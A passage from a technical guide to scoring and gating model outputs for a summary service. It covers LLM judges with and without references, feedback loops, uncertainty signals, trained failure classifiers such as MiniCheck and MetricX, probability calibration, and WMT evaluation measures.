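| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% |
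| Article and reference | 0.618 | 70% |

Showing the judge the reference removed 82% of the gain in precision that came from showing it the article. The proposed explanation is that the judge treats the reference as the full list of permitted content. Suppose an article reports a company's loss and its plans to close a factory, but the reference mentions only the loss. The judge may flag an accurate summary that mentions the factory because the reference doesn't. This result comes from one set of summaries and one judge model, though two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

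*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that the judges tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations.

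The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. Kranti and Vajjala had responses judged correct or incorrect against a ground-truth answer. When there is one right answer, a response that contradicts the reference is wrong, whereas a summary that differs from its reference may be just as good. Kumar and colleagues found this contrast in their data. On questions with one correct answer, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it.

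The two papers also differ on which way an uninformed judge errs, with judges accepting too much in one and flagging too much in the other. The prompts may explain this. A judge that has to decide whether a fluent answer is correct may accept it because it has no reason to reject it. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of possible defects, asked it to report any it found, and on the news summaries kept every defect it reported across three runs. In either case, the judge has little information for telling good outputs from bad ones, and moving the threshold doesn't add any.

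References can also cause problems. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88% of responses. When they disagreed, the judge had nearly always rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it was right but less specific than the official one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge model had learned in training. A small judge may misuse even a correct reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, with the answer key in its prompt, accepted 17% of wrong answers to numerical questions about solar cells, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1%.

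For the summary service, the judge's prompt should contain the article and the criteria, but no reference summary. References are still useful for questions with one right answer, such as "What loss did the company report?"

### Acting on a judge's complaints

A wrong complaint can do more damage when a system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained constraints a program could check, such as avoiding commas. A judge model wrote complaints about each response, the original model revised the response, and the program counted how many constraints the revision met. They repeated the experiment on questions with supporting text and on arithmetic problems.

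| Feedback for the revision | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task's material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Failures found by the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The drop from 84% to 70% came when the judge saw only the response, without the user's request or the constraints. Its complaints led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. An instruction to revise, with no complaints, fixed about as many (98) but broke far fewer (56). On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round of feedback, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

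Few real systems would hide the whole request from a judge. A more realistic test hid only the constraints, as could happen if an operator put them in a system prompt that the judge didn't receive. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The setup for the questions in the table was also realistic, since the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Accuracy fell there too, but a bare instruction to revise lowered it by about as much, so the judge's complaints may not have been the cause.

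Giving the judge the right material didn't guarantee an improvement. On the constraints task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the informed judge in the table, did about as well as an instruction to revise, and it made arithmetic results slightly worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same material, improved results on all three tasks. Without it, Haiku's complaints also made all three worse, though the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error.

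Kumar and colleagues derived many of their predictions from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and wrote them down before running the tests. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when they were written. Only 32 of the 81 tested predictions met their threshold, and 50 went in the predicted direction. This record is a reason to doubt the theory and to treat the smaller effects as provisional. The large difference between judges with and without the source is better supported, because it appeared across several datasets and with all three judges.

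### Signals from the model that wrote the output

A generating model also leaves evidence of its own uncertainty. The oldest signal is *token likelihood*. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time and assigns a probability to each. For an output of $T$ tokens written in response to input $x$, a common score is the average log probability:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

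where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$. The score costs almost nothing because the model computes these probabilities anyway, although some commercial services don't return them.

An average can hide one bad token. Suppose a 30-token summary contains a wrong figure with probability 0.2, and the other 29 tokens each have probability 0.9. The average log probability corresponds to 0.86 per token. A correct summary with unusual wording, in which every token has probability 0.8, would score lower, because likelihood reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about facts.

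SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, checks an output without using token probabilities. It generates several more outputs from the same prompt and measures whether they agree with the original, since they should be more consistent about facts the model has learned than about details it makes up. In one version, a language model compares each sentence of the original with each new sample, giving 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the result is unclear. The sentence's score is the average across samples. For example, if one of five samples supports a founding date, three contradict it and one is unclear, the score is $(0 + 3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7$.

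*Semantic entropy*, also from 2023, measures that variation after grouping answers by meaning. Suppose the summary service asks its model ten times, with the article in the prompt, how much the company lost. "It lost $30 million" and "The loss was $30 million" belong to the same group because each statement implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

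Suppose six answers mean $30 million, three mean $3 million and one means $13 million. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H = 0$, even if the model words them differently. If all ten have different meanings, $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural).

Applying this to whole summaries would treat good summaries as disagreeing when they only select different facts. It is better to split a summary into claims, turn each claim into a question and sample answers. With five claims per summary and ten answers per claim, the service would need 500,000 extra answers a day.

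Methods based on agreement can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. If an article reports that a loss "widened by $3 million to $30 million", and the model misreads this as a $3 million loss in all ten answers, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. A false fact that the model learned in training can produce the same result. High entropy doesn't prove an error either, since the most common answer in the example with three groups may well be correct.

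The summary service has little reason to use sampling as its main check, because a judge that has the article can check the figure against it directly. Agreement between samples is more useful when there is no source, such as when the model answers a factual question from memory. An operator can learn almost nothing from it about whether a story is good, because stories are supposed to vary between samples.

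Probes are a cheaper way to get at the same uncertainty. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. In its simplest form, it takes the activations $h$ at one point in the text and estimates

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Once trained, a probe needs no extra samples, so it can run while the model is writing. It does need access to the model's internals, which rules out most models that an operator can reach only through a commercial service.

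Probes do need training data, but an operator can avoid human labelling by computing semantic entropy for a few thousand answers and training the probe to predict whether the entropy is high or low. A probe trained this way learns to detect unstable answers, so it will tend to miss the mistakes a model makes consistently, as semantic entropy does. Training it on labels from people who have checked the answers could help it catch some of those mistakes, if the model's activations differ when it is wrong.

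## Training a classifier on known failures

A failure classifier reads text, not activations, so it works with any model. It learns what counts as bad from labelled examples instead of from a prompt. For the summary service, building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the inputs. Like a judge model, the classifier should read the article and the summary, but no reference.
2. Assemble examples of bad and good outputs, each with a label.
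3. Train. Developers usually start from an existing language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network until its numbers match the labels as closely as possible.
4. Turn the number into a probability. The raw score depends partly on how many bad examples the training set contained, so it is rarely the chance that a real output is bad.

The labels can be quality scores from people, judgments about whether the source supports a claim, or verdicts that follow from written rules.

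### Regression on human quality scores

Translation researchers have hundreds of thousands of human ratings, so they usually train a scorer to predict the rating itself. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source sentence and its translation into a single input for an encoder, a language model that processes a whole text at once. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, so the numbers for a translated word can reflect whether anything in the source matches it. CometKiwi takes the numbers that each encoder layer produces for a marker at the start of the input, combines them in a weighted sum, and feeds the result to a small network that outputs a score $\hat{y}$.

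Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the human score $y$. Some versions also learn to tag each of the $n$ translated words as OK or BAD, which gives the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2 \; - \; \lambda_w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i} \ln p(y_i).$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct tag for word $i$, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_w$ set the importance of the two parts. The weight $w$ can differ between the tags, so developers can give more weight to errors on BAD words if those words are rare.

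Rei and colleagues first trained their model on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, with references included as extra training material. In the second stage, they left out the references and used ratings collected for quality estimation. They then added 500 examples for each of four language pairs that had no official training data, which raised one version's correlation with human scores by 0.01 to 0.03. Scaling up the model helped more. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 0.10 over the 2022 version.

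In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) started from Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model that normally generates text. They converted it into an encoder, so that each token's representation depends on later tokens as well as earlier ones. They then averaged the representations over all tokens and added a layer that outputs the score. The first training stage used ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, covering nearly 50 language pairs. The second mixed those ratings in equal parts with MQM penalties, which come from professional translators and exist for only a few pairs. A line in the input indicates which kind of score the model should predict.

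They tested this order on a version of the scorer that also had references. After training on non-expert ratings alone, the scorer agreed with people on 50.4% of comparisons between two English-to-German translations of the same text. Training on MQM alone gave 54.7%, and training in two stages gave 55.7%. An operator with many quick labels and a few careful ones could likewise train on the quick ones first and then on a mixture of both.

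Human scores are noisy, however. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, cite correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators on good translation data. They train on pairs instead, so the model has to learn only which translation people rated higher. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the model's scores for the better and worse translations, and $m$ is the difference between their human ratings, the main part of the loss is

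$$-\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^- - m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The finished model can still score one translation at a time. It agreed with people more often than an earlier regression scorer built on the same encoder, by 2.6 points when ranking whole systems but only 0.9 points on individual translations. A gate judges individual translations, so it would benefit only from the smaller gain.

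The summary service has "good" and "bad" labels instead of ratings. Its classifier could use the same joint input with a different loss. With $y = 1$ for a bad summary, $y = 0$ for a good one, and $p$ the classifier's probability that the summary is bad, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$-\,[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,].$$

A bad summary that gets $p = 0.9$ adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets $p = 0.1$ adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

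### Testing whether the source supports each claim

Entailment models, which estimate whether one statement follows from another, closely fit the service's definition of a bad output. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), researchers applied them to summaries in 2019 and found that training on standard entailment datasets transferred poorly to that task.

Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC, published in 2020, on sentences from news articles and false versions of them created by rule, for example by swapping a name or number or adding a negation. Such errors are easy to produce and the labels are nearly always right, but real summaries also contain errors that simple swaps don't imitate, such as joining two true statements into a false one.

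*MiniCheck* (2024) used a language model to write harder examples. Its first method starts from a claim and builds documents around it. Suppose the claim is "The company lost $30 million and will close a factory" (the example is invented):

1. A model splits the claim into two facts, the loss and the closure.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. For the loss, they might be "Revenue was $170 million" and "Costs came to $200 million".
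3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all four sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without the sentence about costs. If the remaining information no longer implies the loss, this document becomes an example that doesn't support the claim.

The two documents cover the same subject in the same style, so a classifier can't tell them apart without checking the facts. GPT-4's task is also easier than the classifier's, because it checks one fact against a few sentences instead of a claim against a whole document. Its labels should therefore be more accurate than its verdicts on the full task would be.

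The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, then the developers remove the section's sentences one at a time and have a model check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The document didn't support the claim in 42% of the examples from the first method and 65% of those from the second. For the best version, the developers added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset and trained a model with 770 million parameters.

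The classifier scored 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, which contains mostly model-written claims and no deliberately inserted errors. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, and AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million entailment examples, scored 61.0%. The clearest evidence for the artificial data is that training AlignScore further on only those 14,000 examples raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7%.

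Small checkers also scored close to some models newer than GPT-4. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured 83.1% accuracy for MiniCheck and 84.3% for GPT-4o on about 3,000 claims from biographies. Across the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck's scores average about 86, compared with 84 for GPT-4o and 87 for the reasoning model o3-mini. None of these comparisons includes a 2026 judge.

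A summary contains several claims, so the gate also needs a rule for combining verdicts. If it rejects a summary whenever any sentence fails, and each of five sentences has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, it would reject $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of good summaries. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, flag a response if it contains a single *confidently* contradicted claim, which should reduce false alarms. But a rule that responded only to contradictions would miss an added founding date, because the article neither states nor denies it. MiniCheck's training data puts contradicted and unmentioned claims in the same "unsupported" class, which fits the service better.

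Splitting sentences into smaller facts before checking them lowered the best MiniCheck model's score by 1.4 points and required two to four times as many checks. Splitting can still help a reviewer find the error, since MiniCheck doesn't indicate which words are wrong. *InFi-Check* (2026) addresses this limitation by training on 15,660 artificial examples labelled with specific kinds of error. Another successor, *FactCG* (2025), adds artificial examples in which the evidence for a claim is spread across several linked facts.

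### Training on data generated from written rules

Some failures can't be caught by checking the output against a source. A chat service that wants to reject dangerous instructions, for example, can't wait to collect thousands of real ones to train a classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes queries for every category, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers then vary the examples and fine-tune language models on them as classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier makes a new prediction at each token, so a system can stop a response partway through.

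In a test on real traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The same increase in refusals at the summary service would mean 38 extra rejections a day. The added computation is small compared with generating several more outputs for each original, but it applies to every request.

Much of the work in such a training set goes into examples that are almost bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier with a data set of about 1.26 million generated records, 97% of them for training and the rest for evaluation and testing:

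| Kind of record | Share | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 35.0% | Content to block |
| Harmless but close to a rule | 47.9% | Content that a crude classifier would block by mistake |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% | Normal use |

Without the middle group, a classifier could learn that any mention of a sensitive subject is harmful. The summary service already lists similar cases in the "doesn't count" column of its failure table. For every summary that turns $30 million into $3 million, its training set should contain one that acceptably rounds $29.6 million to "about $30 million".

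A model asked for a particular kind of example sometimes writes something else, such as a "bad" summary with no error. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reduces this risk by setting the label first. For a system that routes legal messages, a program picks the facts of each message, such as its deadline and type, and works out the labels by fixed rules before the engine writes the text. The developers also divide the phrases and other raw material into four separate sets, so memorising the wording of one set doesn't help a classifier on the others. The text may still fail to express the facts, so somebody should check a sample.

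### Where the bad examples come from

The origin of the bad examples largely determines which failures a classifier can detect:

| Origin | What a classifier can learn | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found in use | Mistakes that the current model really makes | Rare mistakes, and those nobody noticed |
| Deliberately corrupted text | The chosen kinds of damage, with exact labels | Fluent and plausible errors |
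| Failures written by a model | Subtle errors of any kind a developer can describe | Kinds of error that nobody described |

ARGENT was trained entirely on text damaged by shuffling words or altering their forms. Zhang and colleagues labeled each damaged text using either the share of words changed or another program's rating of its similarity to the original. They then tested whether ARGENT could tell real text from machine-written text, which it had not seen in training. On academic papers, it scored the real text at least as high as the generated text in 97% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the best earlier method. On clinical reports, it scored 79.3 on a scale where random ranking gives 50.

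So some of what ARGENT learned from scrambled sentences transferred to machine-written text. But the results are for the best of several versions, and the best version used shuffling on clinical reports and altered word forms on papers. Combining the two on clinical reports gave only 67.7. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that advanced models rarely make such language errors and tend instead to produce generic or made-up content. A classifier trained this way would be unlikely to reject a grammatical summary with a wrong figure.

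Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, corrupted text to fix specific weaknesses. The previous version of their translation scorer often failed to penalise translations that had a part missing or repeated the whole text, and it sometimes overrated fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. They created examples of seven kinds, including empty text with the worst score of 25, translations with a missing part scoring 5 to 25, and references without their final punctuation mark scoring 1. One kind was a perfect translation, with a score of 0. They then tested how often the scorer preferred the original to a new damaged version. The results below are for a version that had references:

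| Artificial failure | Without artificial training examples | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty translation | 51% | 94% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81% | 99% |
| Part missing | 69% | 96% |
| Final punctuation missing | 84% | 85% |

Agreement with professional ratings of ordinary translations hardly changed, rising from 61.2% to 61.8% for English to German and falling from 54.6% to 54.4% for Chinese to English. Each figure comes from a single training run. The artificial examples therefore taught the scorer to detect those particular failures without making it better at detecting ordinary ones. That may still be useful for a gate, since an empty output is rare but obviously unacceptable. The developers also needed few artificial examples. For each kind of failure, they mixed in one per 100 ordinary examples in the first stage and one per 5,000 in the second.

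The punctuation examples failed, perhaps because some were mislabeled. Juraska and colleagues made them by removing the final punctuation mark from reference translations, which they assumed were otherwise perfect. Some of the references were poor, so bad translations had nearly perfect scores in the training data.

Training on model-written failures transfers better, though still incompletely. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a version of MiniCheck on artificial financial claims. On test claims made by the same process, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 67.3 to 86.4. On two outside financial datasets, it rose from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7. A developer who tested only on the artificial claims would have expected about twice the improvement seen on the outside datasets.

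Artificial tests can also make errors look easier to catch than they are. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on detecting faulty citations. Three models caught at least 92% of entries designed to fool them, but only 66% to 73% of 90 entries written by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 itself caught the fewest of those 90. These were prompted models, but trained classifiers may also catch deliberately tricky errors more easily than errors a model produces naturally.

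Even real failures can become outdated when the operator changes models. Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, trained a scorer on the output of one translation system to predict BLEU, the word-overlap measure, without a reference. On three other systems, its correlation with the true BLEU scores was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of a scorer trained on each system's own output. On a fourth, the prompted language model T5, its correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.73 for a scorer trained on T5's output. A version that used only the text, without features such as the translation system's confidence, had a correlation of 0.44 on T5. The summary service should therefore retest its classifier whenever it replaces the model that writes the summaries, especially if the classifier uses that model's token probabilities.

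Their experiment also shows that training on automatic labels first can make results worse. Training on BLEU scores and then on human ratings gave a correlation with human ratings of about zero, compared with 0.20 for training on human ratings alone. Only one of the six automatic measures they tried gave better results than skipping this first step.

A reasonable training set for the summary service would start with model-written errors for each row of the failure table, each paired with a nearly identical good summary. The same model should write both summaries in a pair, or the classifier may learn to recognise the writer's style instead of the error. Developers can add real failures as people find them, but the final test should contain only natural outputs.

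### From a raw score to a probability

Few of the service's summaries are bad, so a classifier could label every summary good and still be right most of the time. To prevent this, developers often train on equal numbers of good and bad examples, or make each bad example count more in the loss. Both methods help the classifier learn to detect bad summaries, but they also make its predicted probabilities of failure too high for real traffic.

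Suppose a classifier trained on half bad examples gives a summary a 0.90 probability of being bad. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of bad divided by the probability of good:

1. A probability of 0.90 means odds of $0.90/0.10 = 9$.
2. In the training set, the odds before reading the text were $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so the evidence in the text multiplied them by 9.
3. In the service, the odds before reading the text are $0.04/0.96 = 1/24$.
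4. The same evidence raises them to $9 \times 1/24 = 0.375$.
5. Odds of 0.375 mean a probability of $0.375/1.375 \approx 0.27$.

Counting gives the same result. In the balanced set, nine summaries with a score of 0.90 are bad for every one that is good. The service has 24 good summaries for every bad one, so at that score there are 24 good summaries for every nine bad ones, and the probability that a summary is bad is $9/33 \approx 0.27$. A summary in the service would need a score above 0.96 to be more likely bad than good.

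More generally, if $t$ is the share of bad examples in training, $b$ the base rate in use, and $p$ the classifier's probability, then

$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{t/(1-t)}.$$

If 35% of the training examples were bad, about the share in HaloGuard's data, a score of 0.90 at the service's base rate would correspond to a probability of about 0.41 that the output is bad.

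The correction doesn't change the order of the scores. It assumes that the original probability was right for the training mixture, and that the good and bad examples in training resembled those in use. Artificial errors usually break the second assumption. If the classifier learned from obvious errors, a bad summary in actual use may score 0.3, and adjusting for the base rate won't separate it from good summaries with the same score.

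A labelled random sample of real outputs allows a fuller correction. Let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the classifier's log odds. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $c$ so that

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + c)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. Setting $a = 1$ and $c = -\ln 24 \approx -3.18$ gives exactly the base-rate correction above. If the classifier is overconfident, the fit will usually choose an $a$ below 1, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The operator can check the result by grouping outputs with similar probabilities. Of 200 summaries with a corrected probability near 0.27, about 54 should be bad. A sample with only 40 bad summaries can support a fit of two numbers, but not much more. The operator should also keep the fitting sample separate from the final test.

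A classifier that ranks answers well may not give usable probabilities. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model trained to estimate how likely an AI's answer is to contain a failure. On one set of conversations, a randomly chosen bad answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 97.6% of the time. But the set contained only 12 bad answers, and F1 was 0.52 at a threshold of 0.5. Flagging all 12 bad answers along with 22 good ones would give that F1.

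A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability either. Tan and Monz convert their raw scores to that range with a formula chosen to spread them out evenly. This makes differences between translations easier to see, but it doesn't show how many translations with a given score are bad. The meaning of a score can also change with the kind of text. *FactCG* tuned a separate threshold for each dataset and left finding a single shared threshold to future work. A service that summarises both news and medical papers should therefore check its probabilities separately for each.

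### When a small classifier is better than a judge model

The strongest argument for a small classifier is cost. *MiniCheck* reports that checking the 13,000 claims in its test set cost $0.24 with its best model and $107 with GPT-4. If the service checks five sentences in each of 10,000 summaries a day, and the articles are about as long as the test documents, it would spend roughly $0.92 a day with the classifier and $412 with GPT-4. Those are 2024 prices, and the difference depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-3.5 would have cost about $18 a day, though it was less accurate. Training the classifier and labelling examples also cost money, so a service with 100 summaries a day might never save enough to cover the expense.

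A small model can also run on the operator's own hardware, without waiting for an outside service. Its weights stay fixed until the operator changes them, so the same input gets practically the same score every time. A threshold needs this consistency because it stops working if the scores shift. A commercial judge's scores may vary from run to run, and its provider may update or withdraw it.

A judge model is better than a classifier when the definition of a bad output is still changing, because adding a criterion to a prompt takes minutes, while a classifier needs new examples and retraining. Judges are also more useful for rare failures with few examples, and for advice or stories, where an entailment model may have no source to check the output against. If reviewers need to know what is wrong with an output, a judge can at least name a criterion, whereas MiniCheck gives only a score.

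A classifier can fail badly on text unlike its training data. The small entailment model that Kumar and colleagues tried failed this way on paraphrases. MiniCheck's developers trained it only on English and didn't test it systematically in other languages. But a small model trained on the right examples can beat a judge even in a language where data is scarce. For *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues collected human scores and short comments on English-to-Malayalam translations. Models with at most 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 of these examples, outperformed larger language models and established translation scorers.

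The summary service could start with a judge while it settles its definitions and collects labels, then train a classifier once it has enough examples. The classifier could score every sentence and send only the uncertain ones to the judge. If those were a tenth of the total, the combined cost at the 2024 GPT-4 price would be about $42 a day.

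## Checking a scorer against human judgement

The summary service might now have both a judge model and a trained classifier, which will disagree about some summaries. To find out which is more reliable, the operator runs both on summaries that people have labelled and measures how well each agrees with the labels. The choice of measure matters because a scorer can be good for one use and poor for another.

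For example, the 2026 WMT competition for translation scorers included chrF, a simple program that counts the short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted to judge translations without a reference. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces some of the results. chrF was almost as good as Gemini at ranking whole translation systems, scoring 0.890 to Gemini's 0.924, where 1 is perfect agreement with people. It was much worse than Gemini at comparing translations of the same text, scoring 0.601 to Gemini's 0.736.

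### Which measure suits which use

| Use | What the scorer has to get right | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out which model writes better summaries | Differences between averages over many outputs | Pairwise accuracy over systems |
| Choosing the best of several summaries of one article | The order of outputs for the same input | Ranking accuracy within each input |
| Rejecting bad summaries | Which side of a threshold each output falls on | Precision and recall at that threshold |

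Competitions mostly cover the first two uses. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, for example, has one measure for selecting the best translation of a single source and another for ranking systems.

A scorer can be perfect for choosing among retries and still fail in a gate. Suppose it always ranks summaries of the same article correctly, but scores every medical summary 20 points lower than an equally good football summary. A gate that used one cutoff for both would reject good medical summaries and pass bad football ones.

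### Agreement about whole systems

The most familiar measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_i$ is the scorer's average for system $i$, $y_i$ is the human average, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means over all systems, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

One very bad system can dominate this sum. Suppose people give five translation systems average scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 20, and a scorer gives the same systems 83, 82, 81, 80 and 20. The scorer ranks the four good systems in reverse order, but $r$ is still 0.997 because both sets of scores put the fifth system far below the rest.

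*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) describes how translation researchers responded to this problem in 2021 by introducing *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs of systems that a scorer puts in the same order as people do. In the example above, the scorer gets only 4 of the 10 pairs right.

Pairwise accuracy still gives full credit or none for each pair, even when the human ratings barely separate the two systems. *Soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) compares strength of evidence instead. For each pair of systems A and B, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value $p^h$. A value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 favours neither. The same test on the scorer's ratings gives $p^m$. Over $K$ pairs,

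$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(1 - |p^h - p^m|\right).$$

If the human ratings give 0.04 for a pair of systems, a scorer that gives 0.30 gets 0.74 for that pair. A scorer that gives 0.90, which favours the wrong system, gets 0.14.

### Agreement about outputs for one input

WMT's 2025 competition used *tie-calibrated accuracy* to measure how well a scorer compares translations of the same text. For every pair of translations of a source text, it checks whether the scorer and the human agree on which is better, or agree that they are equal.

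Ties need special treatment because many scorers produce long decimals and almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Suppose people give three translations 80, 80 and 60, and a scorer gives them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70. If we compare the exact scores, the scorer misses the tie and gets only two of the three pairs right. Calibration treats any difference up to some small $\varepsilon$ as a tie, and picks the $\varepsilon$ that gives the best agreement with people. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the scorer gets all three pairs right. Calibration can only add ties, so it doesn't help a judge that gives everything a 4 out of 5.

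WMT26 used a different measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that PDP uses the difference between two systems' scores on the same text. It is the correlation between the scorer's differences and the human ones, so a scorer does better if it gives large gaps to pairs that people thought very unequal.

### Agreement at a threshold

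To evaluate a gate, developers need its recall and precision at the threshold it will use. Before choosing a threshold, they often compare scorers by their *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false rejection rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half.

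Suppose a scorer gives two bad summaries failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and four good ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the eight possible pairs of a bad summary and a good one, the bad summary gets the higher probability in seven, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The area under the ROC curve is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The area doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing scorers across samples. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. If the summary service can reject no more than 1% of its good summaries, or 96 a day, only the leftmost hundredth of the graph matters, and a scorer with a slightly smaller total area may do better there.

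WMT added a task in 2026 that is much closer to a gate. According to WMT (2026), entrants had to label each translation as error-free or not, with the aim of finding text that could go out without human intervention. The organisers judged the labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of outcomes. With $TP$ for bad outputs rejected, $TN$ for good outputs let through, $FP$ for false rejections and $FN$ for misses,

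$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

MCC gives no credit to a scorer that passes everything. The service's hypothetical gate rejects 340 bad summaries and misses 60, while it delivers 9,120 good summaries and falsely rejects 480, which gives it an MCC of 0.57.

Unlike the area under the curve, MCC changes with the base rate. If half of all summaries were bad, the same gate would have an MCC of 0.80. Garland and Berger (2026), in their WMT26 entry *Pterodactyl*, had little labelled data for Northern Sámi, so they built a development set from 1,000 texts they treated as error-free and 1,000 they had damaged at random. They describe the set as somewhat artificial. An MCC measured on this evenly split set would probably be too high for a stream in which most outputs are good.

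### What WMT found in 2026

WMT26 covered 21 language pairs, with eight marked as priorities. WMT describes segments several sentences long, which human annotators rated with three translations on screen at once. These are some of the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for predicting quality scores, averaged over the eight priority pairs:

| Scorer | Needs a reference | Ranking systems (SPA) | Comparing translations (PDP) |
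| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22, a trained scorer | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

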